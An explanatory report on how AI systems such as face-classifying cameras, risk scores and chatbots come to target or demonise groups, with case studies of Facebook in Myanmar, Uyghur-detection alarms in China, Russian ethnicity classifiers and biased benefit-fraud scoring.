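# AI systems built to target or demonise groups, and the risk of built-in political or ethnic bias

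## What does it mean for an AI system to be built against a group?

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces in crowds, benefit offices use it to score applicants for fraud risk, and hospitals use it to rank patients by need. People also ask AI chatbots about politics and religion. Any of these systems can treat one group worse than another. Sometimes somebody wanted that result, or knew about it and carried on, though engineers and regulators mostly discuss such bias as an accident caused by poor data or careless testing.

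The designer of a system is anyone who decides how it behaves, whether that is the developer, the owner, or the agency that specifies and configures it. A police department that orders a camera with a particular alarm is a designer even if none of its staff can write code. Targeting means singling out members of a group for surveillance, suspicion, denial of a service or force. Demonising means presenting a group as evil, dangerous or less than human. The two often occur together, but a camera can target a minority without producing any statement about it, and a chatbot can demonise a minority without affecting any particular member's benefits or liberty.

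Encoded bias is a systematic tilt for or against a group that forms part of the system, whether or not anyone intended it. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) contrast bias with random error, which balances out on average, in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 1270. A face recogniser that fails on one face in fifty in every group is just inaccurate. If it fails on one in a hundred faces from one group and one in ten from another, it has an encoded bias. A test can show that the system has this bias, but whether somebody built it against the group depends on what people wanted, knew and did.

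### Where a designer can tilt a system

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. Developers gather examples, such as photographs, and people label each one. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels, and can then categorise new photographs. A risk score typically applies the same method to people's records. Developers take past cases with a known outcome, such as proven fraud, and the program finds which combinations of age, income, address and other details went with that outcome. It then gives each new applicant a number that in effect measures how closely they resemble the past cases.

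A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text until it is good at predicting which words come next. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Finally, the operator gives the chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user normally does not see.

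An AI system can be turned against a group as early as the choice of its task. When a customer orders a detector for an ethnic group, the most important decision has been made before anyone collects a photograph. Schwartz and colleagues place this choice in a "pre-design" stage, where people decide how to frame the problem and whether it needs AI at all, and they stress that it matters who has the power to decide.

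Developers rarely have data on the thing they care about, so they use a related measure as the label, such as convictions in place of crimes. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Thematic Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Racial Discrimination* (2024) describes how police watch one group more closely for decades, courts convict its members more often, and a tool trained on those convictions then rates the group as higher risk, even though the convictions also reflect the closer policing.

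Designers also choose the input variables, the facts about a person that go into the calculation. They can include ethnicity, or leave it out and still get much the same result through a proxy, which is data that stands in for a trait the system is not given. The Commission gives the example of postcodes. Where people of similar background live close together, a score that uses postcodes indirectly uses ethnicity.

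The threshold, the score above which something happens to a person, can affect one group more than another even though the number refers to neither. Suppose an office applies a fraud score from 0 to 100 to two groups, each with 10,000 honest claimants. With the threshold at 80, the system flags 200 honest people in one group and 600 in the other. The false positive rate, which is the share of people without the trait sought whom the system flags anyway, is therefore 2% in the first group and 6% in the second. If the office lowers the threshold to 70, the rates rise to 5% and 15%, putting 300 more honest people under suspicion in the first group and 900 more in the second.

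Chatbots have two further points of their own where bias can enter. In fine-tuning, a designer can choose examples whose answers about a party or a minority all lean the same way, and that bias becomes part of the model and every copy of it. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that steers the model without changing it. Editing it takes far less work than fine-tuning, since an owner can rewrite a sentence in minutes. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed what its chatbot Grok said by editing such instructions.

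Most bias at these points can arise without anyone planning it. In a NIST publication, Schwartz and colleagues sort the sources of AI bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary procedures of institutions that favour some groups, and it requires no conscious prejudice, only a majority following existing rules. Statistical and computational bias arises when the data do not represent the population, or when developers apply a model beyond the kind of data they trained it on. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build a system or read its output, such as staff who stop checking a machine because it is usually right. The publication acknowledges that people can introduce bias "purposefully or inadvertently". But all three definitions describe bias that can occur without anybody wanting it, so the categories help to trace where a bias came from but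 are little help in deciding who is responsible for it.

### Four degrees of responsibility

Dividing harm into intended and unintended does not work well either. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 descriptions of AI risks from 65 existing classifications and coded each for intent. Of these, 34% presented the risk as intentional, 35% presented it as unintentional, and the rest were unclear. These are shares of what people have written about, not of what has happened. The repository counts a risk as intentional if it comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that test, a company that expects its product to hurt a minority, would prefer that it didn't, and sells it anyway would be classed with a company that set out to hurt them. Four degrees separate the cases better.

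In the most extreme cases, the system's purpose is to harm the group. For example, Chinese firms tested a "Uyghur alarm", a camera function designed to alert police when it classifies a face as belonging to the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority. Its only use is to expose Uyghurs to the police.

A designer may instead have an ordinary goal and knowingly use a group trait to pursue it. The Dutch tax authority wanted to find fraud in childcare benefits, and it gave applicants higher risk scores if they were not Dutch nationals. The officials decided that being a foreigner was grounds for suspicion, even if they did not dislike foreigners.

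In a weaker case, the designer learns that the system is hurting a group and tolerates it, without having sought the harm or used the trait. Facebook's conduct in Myanmar is the best-documented possible example.

Finally, an AI system can harm a group without anyone noticing. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes a 2019 finding about software that many hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it on past healthcare spending, which it used as a measure of need. Black patients had less money to spend on care than white patients, so the software rated white patients as needier. Nobody found the disparity until researchers looked for it.

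A system can move between these degrees without any change to its code. For example, a hospital that kept using the unaltered software after reading the 2019 finding had gone from not noticing the problem to knowing about it.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in Myanmar. In August 2017 the security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 of them from their homes. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide (Solomon, 2026, *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*). The court judges states and has no jurisdiction over companies.

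Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, used ranking software to choose which posts each person saw. The software favoured posts likely to hold attention, because that helped Facebook sell advertising. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how this worked against the Rohingya. Accounts linked to the military and to Buddhist nationalist groups posted that the Rohingya were subhuman invaders. When readers commented on and shared these posts, the software showed them to more people. Users wrote the demonising posts, and the system Facebook designed distributed them without needing a variable for ethnicity.

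In 2014, activists and Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", for people to post under hateful content. According to Matt Schissler, an academic then working in Yangon, the software counted each sticker as a sign that people enjoyed the post, and spread it further. Publishers also had a financial incentive to seek engagement after Facebook brought to Myanmar, around 2016, a programme that paid them according to clicks and views. In 2015 legitimate media ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there; by 2017 they ran two, and by 2018 none.

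Facebook knew a great deal about the general danger. Activists raised hate speech in Myanmar with its policy staff from November 2012 onwards, but in mid-2014 the company had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country. In March 2015 Schissler gave a presentation at its California headquarters, and when an employee asked whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide, he answered that it was a real possibility. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology organisation in Myanmar, told staff that Facebook might become what radio had been in Rwanda, where broadcasters helped to drive the genocide of 1994. He repeated the warning in January 2017, seven months before the massacres.

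The evidence about the ranking itself is weaker. An internal presentation from 2016 attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to Facebook's own recommendation tools, but it was based on research on political groups in Germany. In 2020, another internal document recorded that over 70% of the views of a video by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya agitator, came from the platform's automatic recommendations. Both documents make it likely that the software also amplified anti-Rohingya posts in 2017, but neither measures by how much. Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022), the summary published with the report, says the company failed to act on what it "knew or should have known" about its algorithms. That phrase covers both negligence, if the company only should have known, and toleration of the harm, if it knew. Toleration is a fair description of the company's response to the spread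 of hatred on the platform. The case for applying it to the ranking's share in that spread is good, but partly inferred from later documents.

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar was more cautious. It reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". It said the extent to which posts had led to real violence still needed independent examination. The mission did not look at how Facebook ranked posts. One of its members, Chris Sidoti, later told Amnesty that the mission had no information on how the software worked.

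Facebook responded in November 2018 with *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, in which Warofka (2018), a product policy manager, agreed that before that year the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. The remedies he listed were mostly about moderation: 99 new reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, and action on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in one quarter, 63% of which Facebook had found before anyone reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. Facebook would also reduce the distribution of violent, dehumanising or sensational posts. Warofka did not discuss whether its ranking had spread such posts. The assessment itself, which Facebook paid for and the non-profit BSR carried out, concluded that the company had not caused or contributed to violations "via its own actions", according to PBS's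 *As Facebook Addresses Role in Myanmar Violence, Look Back at Early Warnings*. That conclusion is hard to defend if ranking counts as one of the company's actions, and critics faulted BSR for leaving the algorithms out.

In May 2022 Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred of the Rohingya. Meta pointed to its investments in response to the events of 2017 but, citing litigation, would not discuss earlier years. When Amnesty sent Meta the report's allegations in June, the company declined to comment. Some of that litigation has continued. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that two women asked a US appeals court to rehear their suit over the algorithms and that Meta opposed the request.

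Outsiders still cannot measure the amplification. Monitors for Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tried for months to do so and gave up because platforms disclose too little, but they could count removals. They found 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026, 57% of them aimed at the Rohingya. Within a month, 132 had disappeared. The monitors reported the other 100 and appealed against every refusal, but 84 stayed online. The sample was not random, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such posts are.

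### The same output from different intentions

Anti-discrimination law mainly classifies decisions by how they treat people. Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in US law) means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, ethnicity, religion or sex. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) means applying a seemingly neutral rule that burdens one group more, without sufficient justification. As a rule of thumb in hiring, US enforcement agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if 50% of one group and 35% of another pass an employer's test, the second rate is 70% of the first, which would generally count as such evidence.

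A score that subtracts points for an applicant's ethnic origin discriminates directly, even if its designer believes that origin predicts fraud. The hospital software seems to discriminate indirectly, because it applies the same rule to everyone but puts a heavier burden on Black patients.

Proxies make this distinction hard to draw. Suppose two benefit offices use identical scores that add points for certain postcodes. In one office, an analyst kept the postcodes because they made the predictions slightly more accurate. In the other, a manager wanted more checks on an ethnic minority, knew he could not enter ethnicity, and picked the postcodes where its members live. The offices differ only in why someone chose the variable, which no test of the outputs can reveal. Evidence of the reason has to come from specifications, contracts, emails and witnesses, or from what the office did after someone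 showed it the result.

In October 2018 Douglas Yeung, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published an essay in Scientific American, *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, warning that people might deliberately use training data to bias AI systems. They would not have to tamper with the data, because many data sets are already biased. An attacker could knowingly train a system on one of these and afterwards blame the industry's well-known failings. Yeung called this "plausible deniability" and expected that malicious intent would be hard to prove. The possible attackers he listed were lenders and employers hiding discrimination, hate groups, parties redrawing electoral districts, and foreign states hoping to sharpen divisions. The essay describes an incentive for this kind of abuse but reports no case in which anyone had carried it out.

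Yeung also suggested that motive "may be beside the point", since any bias is a flaw that needs repair. That is about right for a family wrongly flagged as fraudsters, and the correction to the score is the same in both offices. But motive matters more to what happens afterwards. Once the analyst learns that the postcode burdens a minority, the only reason to keep it is a little accuracy, while the manager who is told to remove it has a strong reason to look for another proxy.

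## Which cameras have been built to recognise an ethnic group?

Police forces asked Chinese camera makers for software that recognised a particular minority, which they named. The makers therefore did not need a proxy for ethnicity, as a benefits manager would if barred from including ethnicity in a score. The manuals, patents and contracts for this software describe its purpose unusually openly, but they contain much less about what happened to the people it identified.

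Evidence about these cameras can establish four separate things: capability, sale, deployment and harm. A manual may show that a company's software can label a face by ethnicity. A contract may show that a customer ordered it, and police records may show that it was used on the public. Establishing harm requires evidence that officers stopped, questioned or detained somebody as a result.

### From a face to an alert

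Most people know facial recognition as a way of identifying someone. The software first finds the faces in a picture, a step called face detection. It then turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from photos of known people, such as those in a police register. If two lists are similar enough, the software returns a name.

Face attribute analysis starts with the same detection step but doesn't need to identify the person. A classifier scores the face against a set of labels such as "wears glasses", "over 60" or "Uyghur". The system attaches the ethnicity label to any passer-by whose score is above the threshold. If an operator has also switched on an alarm for that label, the system alerts the police, even if nobody suspects the passer-by of a crime.

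*Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Conor Healy, 2021) treats ethnicity detection as a distinct technology, although companies often sell it as an extra feature of facial recognition. Healy is government director of IPVM, a US firm that researches the surveillance industry, and he wrote the report as expert evidence for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London. He explains that a developer would need thousands of Uyghur faces sorted by hand, which probably means thousands of hours of labour. So somebody has to decide to pay for a Uyghur detector, because it doesn't appear as a by-product of building a face recogniser.

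Someone also has to choose which groups the software can tell apart, because faces don't come sorted into a fixed set of ethnic categories. In the documents Healy collected, Dahua, a camera maker, offered two labels, "Uyghur" and "Non-Uyghur". Its competitor Tiandy offered four: "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs". A patent application by Megvii, a facial recognition company, had five, including "non-Han" and "unknown" (the Han are China's majority). A manual from the cloud provider Alibaba described a check for whether a face "is a minority (Uyghur)", treating the two terms as equivalent. Three Russian companies sorted faces into roughly Asian, Black, white and Indian, so someone who sets off an alarm in Dahua's system would probably be classed only as Asian in theirs. China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups, and a designer who reduces them to Uyghurs and everyone else builds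 the customer's interest in Uyghurs into the software before training begins.

### The Huawei and Megvii test

Megvii tested an alarm of this kind with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a test report dated 8 January 2018 and marked confidential. IPVM found the report on Huawei's own European website through a Google search, and Huawei deleted it shortly after IPVM asked for comment.

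The two companies wanted to know whether Megvii's software would run on Huawei's equipment. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied the facial recognition. The report listed dozens of "basic functions" that Huawei had verified, including "Uyghur alert", which was recorded as "passed". The software also passed a separate check of whether it could determine ethnicity as part of "face attribute analysis".

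John Honovich, IPVM's president, told CNBC that Megvii's software would generate an alarm and send it to Huawei's system, where police could review it and respond, according to a story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The operator could also call up the ten seconds of video before and after the detection, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities*.

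The report is strong evidence of capability, but the companies were checking that the function worked on Huawei's equipment, and "passed" doesn't show how often it mistook one group for another. The report is also good evidence of purpose, since someone must have decided to create an alarm for one ethnic group. It names no customer or place of use, so it doesn't prove that the function was sold or deployed.

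Neither company denied that the document was genuine. Huawei told IPVM that it was "simply a test", that the system had not been used in the real world, and that Huawei supplied only general-purpose products. Megvii replied that its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", and would not discuss the document on the record. Megvii's answer is very hard to reconcile with a test that its software passed for both labelling ethnicity and raising an alarm about Uyghurs.

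Huawei's first answer is at least consistent with the document. A week later the company went further and said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. But Healy points out that in July 2018 Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had applied for a patent on a system that could identify the race of passers-by as either Han or Uyghur. The application shows that Huawei's interest went beyond checking somebody else's software, though it doesn't show that the system became a product.

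Biometric Update's *Chinese province to use facial recognition to track foreign journalists and others* reports on a later project in Henan province. The Chinese firm Neusoft, backed by Huawei's cloud services, won a tender for a system to track journalists, foreign students and migrant women, and to track people by ethnicity. The project's list of tags included "Ethnicity - Han / Uyghur". When IPVM asked Huawei whether it would do anything about this, a spokesperson had no further comment. The "general-purpose" defence settles little here, because Huawei could supply the cloud for such a system without writing the code that sorts people, and the police could still filter people by ethnicity.

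### Hikvision, Dahua and what the police ordered

Hikvision and Dahua, both based in Hangzhou, China, are the world's two largest makers of surveillance equipment. According to Healy, Hikvision inadvertently revealed an "ethnic minority" detector during a demonstration at an industry summit in 2018. In 2019 its Chinese website described a camera that identified Uyghurs specifically. In July 2022 the company claimed to have stopped fitting cameras with such software. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports that in December 2022 the government of Chengmai County, on the island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million contract specifying Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection. According to Biometric Update, the contract described the software as a "standard configuration".

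The Chengmai contract is evidence that Hikvision sold Uyghur detection five months after it claimed to have stopped. An official may have copied an old specification, and the contract doesn't show that anyone switched the function on. But a buyer could still order the function as part of Hikvision's ordinary package.

Dahua's record is similar. The company denied selling an "ethnicity-focused recognition function" after IPVM found one in its code in November 2020. A few months later, IPVM and the Los Angeles Times published Dahua documents about "real-time Uyghur warnings", according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. Healy explains that these were a function of Heart of City, Dahua's policing software, which could automatically send police a report when it classified someone on camera as Uyghur. One document also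 mentioned a category of "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations", with no criteria for who belonged in it. The documents prove that Dahua had built the function and was offering it to police, but they describe a product and contain no record of a specific warning reaching a police station.

Chinese police have explicitly sought cameras that recognise Uyghurs, and their documents are more damning than the sellers'. In 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, that included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions of facial recognition systems. The ministry never published that draft. A similar standard published that year included "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming a group, but police tenders continued to name Uyghurs. A tender from Yulin, in the southern region of Guangxi, required the system to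 support the attributes "(Uyghur, Han)", and one from Suqian, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, required it to analyse passers-by for age, gender, glasses "or Uyghurs". IPVM counted 12 such government projects across the country. The German outlet Table.Media later obtained tenders from police in Shanghai, Chengdu and Zhejiang province, the latest from 2023.

The agencies that wrote "Uyghur" into these tenders shaped the design more than the engineers who carried out the orders. Yulin and Suqian are far from Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. In both places, the software could pick a handful of Uyghurs out of a mostly Han crowd.

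The strongest evidence that police used the software comes from a 2019 New York Times investigation, which The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* summarises. Over one month, authorities in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia screened whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times. This figure may count the same person more than once, but it shows that the software was used on the public. The investigation also found that police used facial recognition to target Uyghurs in Hangzhou, Wenzhou and across Fujian province.

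Most of the documents about the companies reached the public through IPVM, which writes about them with open anger. That matters less because the evidence does not rest on IPVM's descriptions. When IPVM asked the companies about a page, they usually deleted it, and the New York Times and Table.Media independently found the same kind of software.

None of these documents describes a specific case in which a camera's alert led an officer to stop someone.

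### When the police already know

Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group, so once a camera has identified someone, police can look up that person's ethnicity without software that guesses it. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a January 2022 tender from the counter-terrorism department of the Hangzhou police. The department wanted data from local universities to track Uyghur students, whom it classed as "people of concern". The software was to calculate a terrorism risk index for each person and alert officers to "abnormal behaviors", including unusual purchases, gatherings at religious sites and nights in off-campus hotels. The winning bidder priced the part for tracking Uyghur students at about $23,000. The tender and the bid prove the purchase, but not whether the system worked or how it affected any student.

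A camera at a mosque entrance records mostly Muslims, even if its software does not label ethnicity. Healy reports that Hikvision's contract for Moyu County in Xinjiang required facial recognition at the entrance of each of the county's 967 mosques.

The best evidence of harm comes from a system of this second kind. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data on people in Xinjiang and flags some of them for the police to investigate. In early 2018 researchers obtained a copy of the phone app through which officers receive its instructions, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* reports their findings. They had no password, so they never logged in or saw the central system. The app's forms, menus and code showed them what officers had to do, but not how often officers did it.

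IJOP does not recognise ethnicity. Much of it seems to run on simple rules, such as investigating when a car's driver is not its registered owner. It sent officers to ask why somebody had used more electricity than normal, or why a phone had gone "off-grid". People came under suspicion for using any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, or for having a relative who had recently got a new phone number. Some triggers were religious, such as donating to a mosque, but most mentioned neither religion nor ethnicity, and the system appears to have gathered data on everyone in Xinjiang.

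The targeting came from the campaign in which the app was used. Since late 2016 the Chinese government had subjected Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass detention and political indoctrination, and by credible estimates was holding up to a million of them in camps. Officials stayed in Muslim families' homes and entered what they learned into apps like this one. Even a rule about WhatsApp that is neutral as written targets a group when the state applies it during a campaign against that group and sends people to a camp for breaking it.

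When IJOP matched someone at a checkpoint, the code gave the officer three possible actions, which were to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Former residents said that after police found WhatsApp on the phone of a man visiting from abroad, his wife sent a receipt to show that it had come with the phone, but the authorities took him to a camp anyway. Another man, released from detention as innocent, set off an orange alarm when he entered a shopping mall a week later, and police told him to stay away from public places. These accounts don't link each detention to a particular line of code. But the app contains an order to arrest, and the witnesses describe arrests and restrictions for the things it lists, which is far more evidence than anyone has for the camera alarms.

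Other evidence doesn't depend on the app. The Intercept (2021) obtained a police database from Xinjiang containing millions of text messages and phone records. Former residents who had applied for asylum abroad were flagged in it as terrorists.

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the report on Huawei and Megvii as "purely slander" in a fax to CNBC, which IPVM reproduces. The ministry said that China uses facial recognition to prevent crime, goes no further than countries in Europe and America, and is "not targeting any particular ethnic groups". Chinese authorities describe the camps as places of vocational training that help to fight extremism. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. There had been real violence in the region, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi, its capital. Counter-terrorism could explain close surveillance of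 particular suspects, but not an inquiry into somebody's electricity bill, and the word "terrorism" appeared on only one of the pages that Human Rights Watch examined. Police forces also named Uyghurs in their tenders, which contradicts the ministry's claim that China doesn't target any ethnic group.

### Newer AI in 2025 and 2026

There is good recent evidence of what Chinese police are buying, but little on whether newer AI sorts people by ethnicity. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, examined government procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment, were acquiring AI-based biometric technology, and still relied heavily on Hikvision despite US sanctions.

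C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms and flagged any contract with at least two of them. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that the search flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which list the police as the buyer. It also repeats the study's warning that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) quotes terms from the study, including "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The phrase suggests that official documents still refer to the idea behind the 2018 alarm, possibly in a broader form that covers every minority. It doesn't show how many police forces have bought such an alarm.

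In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would have compared transport bookings with police records to spot Uyghurs who were travelling, according to The Washington Times (2025). The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the tool, so the request is evidence only of an intention. The proposed system resembles IJOP more than a camera alarm, because it would start from records of people the police already knew.

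Other news from 2026 is easy to overinterpret. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports that manufacturers at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June showed cameras that they said measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation", but these are sales claims. In November Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their camera network. Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, reports that the police say officers will review whatever it flags. The system identifies people, and there is no sign that it labels them by ethnicity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, expect AI to help enforce a new Chinese law on ethnic unity, which among other things forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" that unity. This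 seems likely, but it is still a forecast.

### Russia

In July 2021 IPVM reported that four of Russia's biggest facial analytics companies, AxxonSoft, Tevian, VisionLabs and NtechLab, had built tools to classify faces by race or ethnicity. Bacchi (2021) asked each company about this for *'Racist' facial recognition sparks ethical concerns in Russia*.

AxxonSoft said the function had entered its product "inadvertently", in another company's software, and disabled it after the enquiry. VisionLabs had advertised its version but said it had never licensed it, partly because European data protection law might forbid it. The EU has since banned some biometric categorisation. Tevian defended its tool, which police used to search for suspects from descriptions. NtechLab did not reply. The Russian state partly owns the company, and Moscow's camera network relies on its software.

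AxxonSoft's account is plausible. If it is true, the company was among those that hadn't noticed, until a journalist wrote to it. It is also the only one of the four companies known to have removed the feature in response, which apparently took little more than deciding to do it.

The 2021 evidence from Russia showed that companies had developed and advertised ethnicity recognition, but there was no indication that police had used it against minorities. IPVM had found no customers using the feature, according to Biometric Update's *Ethnicity recognition found among Russian face biometrics providers’ features*. That August, Moscow's government invited bids to upgrade its camera system, with plans for search filters "such as by gender, age, or race", as Human Rights Watch reported in *Russia*. Contracts published a year later confirmed that the city was running algorithms from NtechLab, Tevian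 and VisionLabs (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system*, 2022), but did not show whether the race feature was on.

About 50,000 of St Petersburg's cameras can now sort people into six races and nationalities, according to remarks by a speaker named Nikonov that the local outlet Peterburgsky Dnevnik published in connection with the city's budget for 2026 to 2028. The stated purpose is to find districts where certain groups concentrate, and to let police monitor gatherings of immigrants and overcrowded flats. The remarks amount to an open statement that the system is in use. No results were public at the time, either on crimes solved or on people wrongly stopped.

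### Why a more accurate alarm is not a better one

There are good reasons to doubt that these systems work well. Honovich told CNBC he was sceptical of ethnic recognition "even in perfect conditions", let alone with bad angles and poor light. A sample result in a manual from Kingsoft, a Chinese cloud provider, gave only 48.7% confidence that a face was Uyghur.

Even a system whose error rates look low would raise mostly false alarms when the group is a small part of the crowd. Suppose cameras watch 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 belong to the group. If the software detects 90% of them, it raises 1,800 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000 people, it raises 4,900 false ones, so 27% of its alarms are correct. With 200 group members in the crowd, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 4,990 false ones, and fewer than 4% would be correct. Alarms are therefore least reliable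 in cities with few Uyghurs, where police have the most to gain from better software.

Suppose a new version detects 99% of the group in the first crowd, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. False alarms drop from 4,900 to 98, which benefits people outside the group. But correct alarms rise from 1,800 to 1,980, so the camera alerts the police to another 180 people because of their ethnicity. A search for Uyghurs harms the people it correctly identifies as well as those it misidentifies, whereas in a search for a kidnapper, correct alarms are the aim and only false ones do harm.

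Vadim Konushin, Tevian's chief executive, told Bacchi that the technology was still too rudimentary to target specific minorities. If algorithms improved a lot, he said, it could become possible for the technology to profile everyone automatically and signal officers to check on minorities, "which is frightful".

The best argument for ethnic labels is that they can help find a suspect from a description, which is the use Tevian and AxxonSoft gave. A patent by the Chinese company SenseTime gives the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. If a witness had described a robber that way, an officer checking footage by eye would look for the same features, and greater accuracy would spare innocent people. But a system that can run such a search must be able to put an ethnic label on anyone who walks past, and its operator can also set an alarm for that label.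 Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law, quoted by Biometric Update, puts ethnic classification among the tools that have "no positive application and plenty of negative applications". Her judgement is fair for an alarm that goes off when nobody has reported a crime, but a little too strong for a search after a robbery.

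## When does a government risk score target a group?

Benefits offices, visa sections and immigration police have far more people on their books than their staff can examine, so they use risk scores to decide whom to examine first. Unlike the camera alarms that Chinese police ordered, a risk score rarely names a group, and the agency can usually point to a lawful aim such as stopping fraud. Whether the score targets a group depends on what goes into it and on what officials do with the people who score highest.

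### How a group gets into the number

The simplest score is a points table. An office might give a claimant 20 points for a recent change of address, 15 for an income that varies from month to month and 10 for a first application. It adds up each claimant's points, sorts the list, and checks as many people from the top as it has time for. In a machine-learned score, the program sets the points itself, often for combinations of factors too complex to fit in a table. Both kinds produce a ranking, so a claimant can move up the list only if another moves down.

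A high risk score is not evidence that a person did anything wrong. A mismatch between a claimant's declared income and the employer's payroll return is a fact about that claimant, but a score built from age, family size and neighbourhood is based on other people who resemble them. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) uses the term risk profiling for this second kind of reasoning, in which an authority estimates how likely people are to break a rule and then investigates or punishes them based on group probabilities.

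A group is most visible in a risk score when group membership is an explicit variable. If an office adds points for a foreign passport, anyone who can read the scoring table or the code can see this.

Proxies for group membership are harder to spot. France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has given each recipient a risk score between zero and one since 2010. About 32 million people live in households that receive money from the fund. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the source code in 2023. According to Amnesty International, the score rose for people who had a low income, had no job, lived in an underserved neighbourhood, spent much of their income on rent, or worked while having a disability. Ethnicity is not among the listed criteria, but neighbourhood can act as a proxy for it, and the disability criterion comes close to naming a group directly. Amnesty, La Quadrature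 and other organisations asked France's highest administrative court in 2024 to stop the system. They later obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that acknowledged discriminatory effects.

The third way group membership can affect a risk score is through records of past enforcement, such as convictions that partly reflect closer policing of the group. This can happen even if nobody adds group membership to the data or thinks about the group.

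The purpose of a score can change too. Colombia built SISBEN to rate how poor people were and direct help to them. Starting with the fourth version, launched in 2021, the government also used the data to look for inconsistencies and reduce the number of people who could claim help, according to research that Amnesty cites.

### Ten thousand claimants

An invented example shows how the first and third of these work together. A benefits office has 10,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are foreign nationals and 9,000 are citizens. In both groups, 2% make an error in their claims. The office believes that foreigners are riskier and adds points to their risk scores, so it checks 30% of foreigners and 3% of citizens. Within each group, the people it picks are no more likely than anyone else to have made an error.

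| | Foreign nationals | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors made | 20 | 180 |
| Claimants checked | 300 | 270 |
| Errors found, on average | 6 | 5.4 |
| Errors missed, on average | 14 | 174.6 |

Foreigners made 20 of the 200 errors (10%) but account for 6 of the 11.4 errors found (53%). A manager who looks only at the errors found will conclude from accurate figures that the office was right to suspect foreigners.

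The extra points did not help the office find more errors. If it had picked 570 people at random, it would have checked about 57 foreigners and 513 citizens and found 11.4 errors on average, the same number as with the points. But the points shifted checks onto foreigners. The false positive rate is 30% for foreigners and 3% for citizens, so an honest foreigner is ten times as likely as an honest citizen to be investigated.

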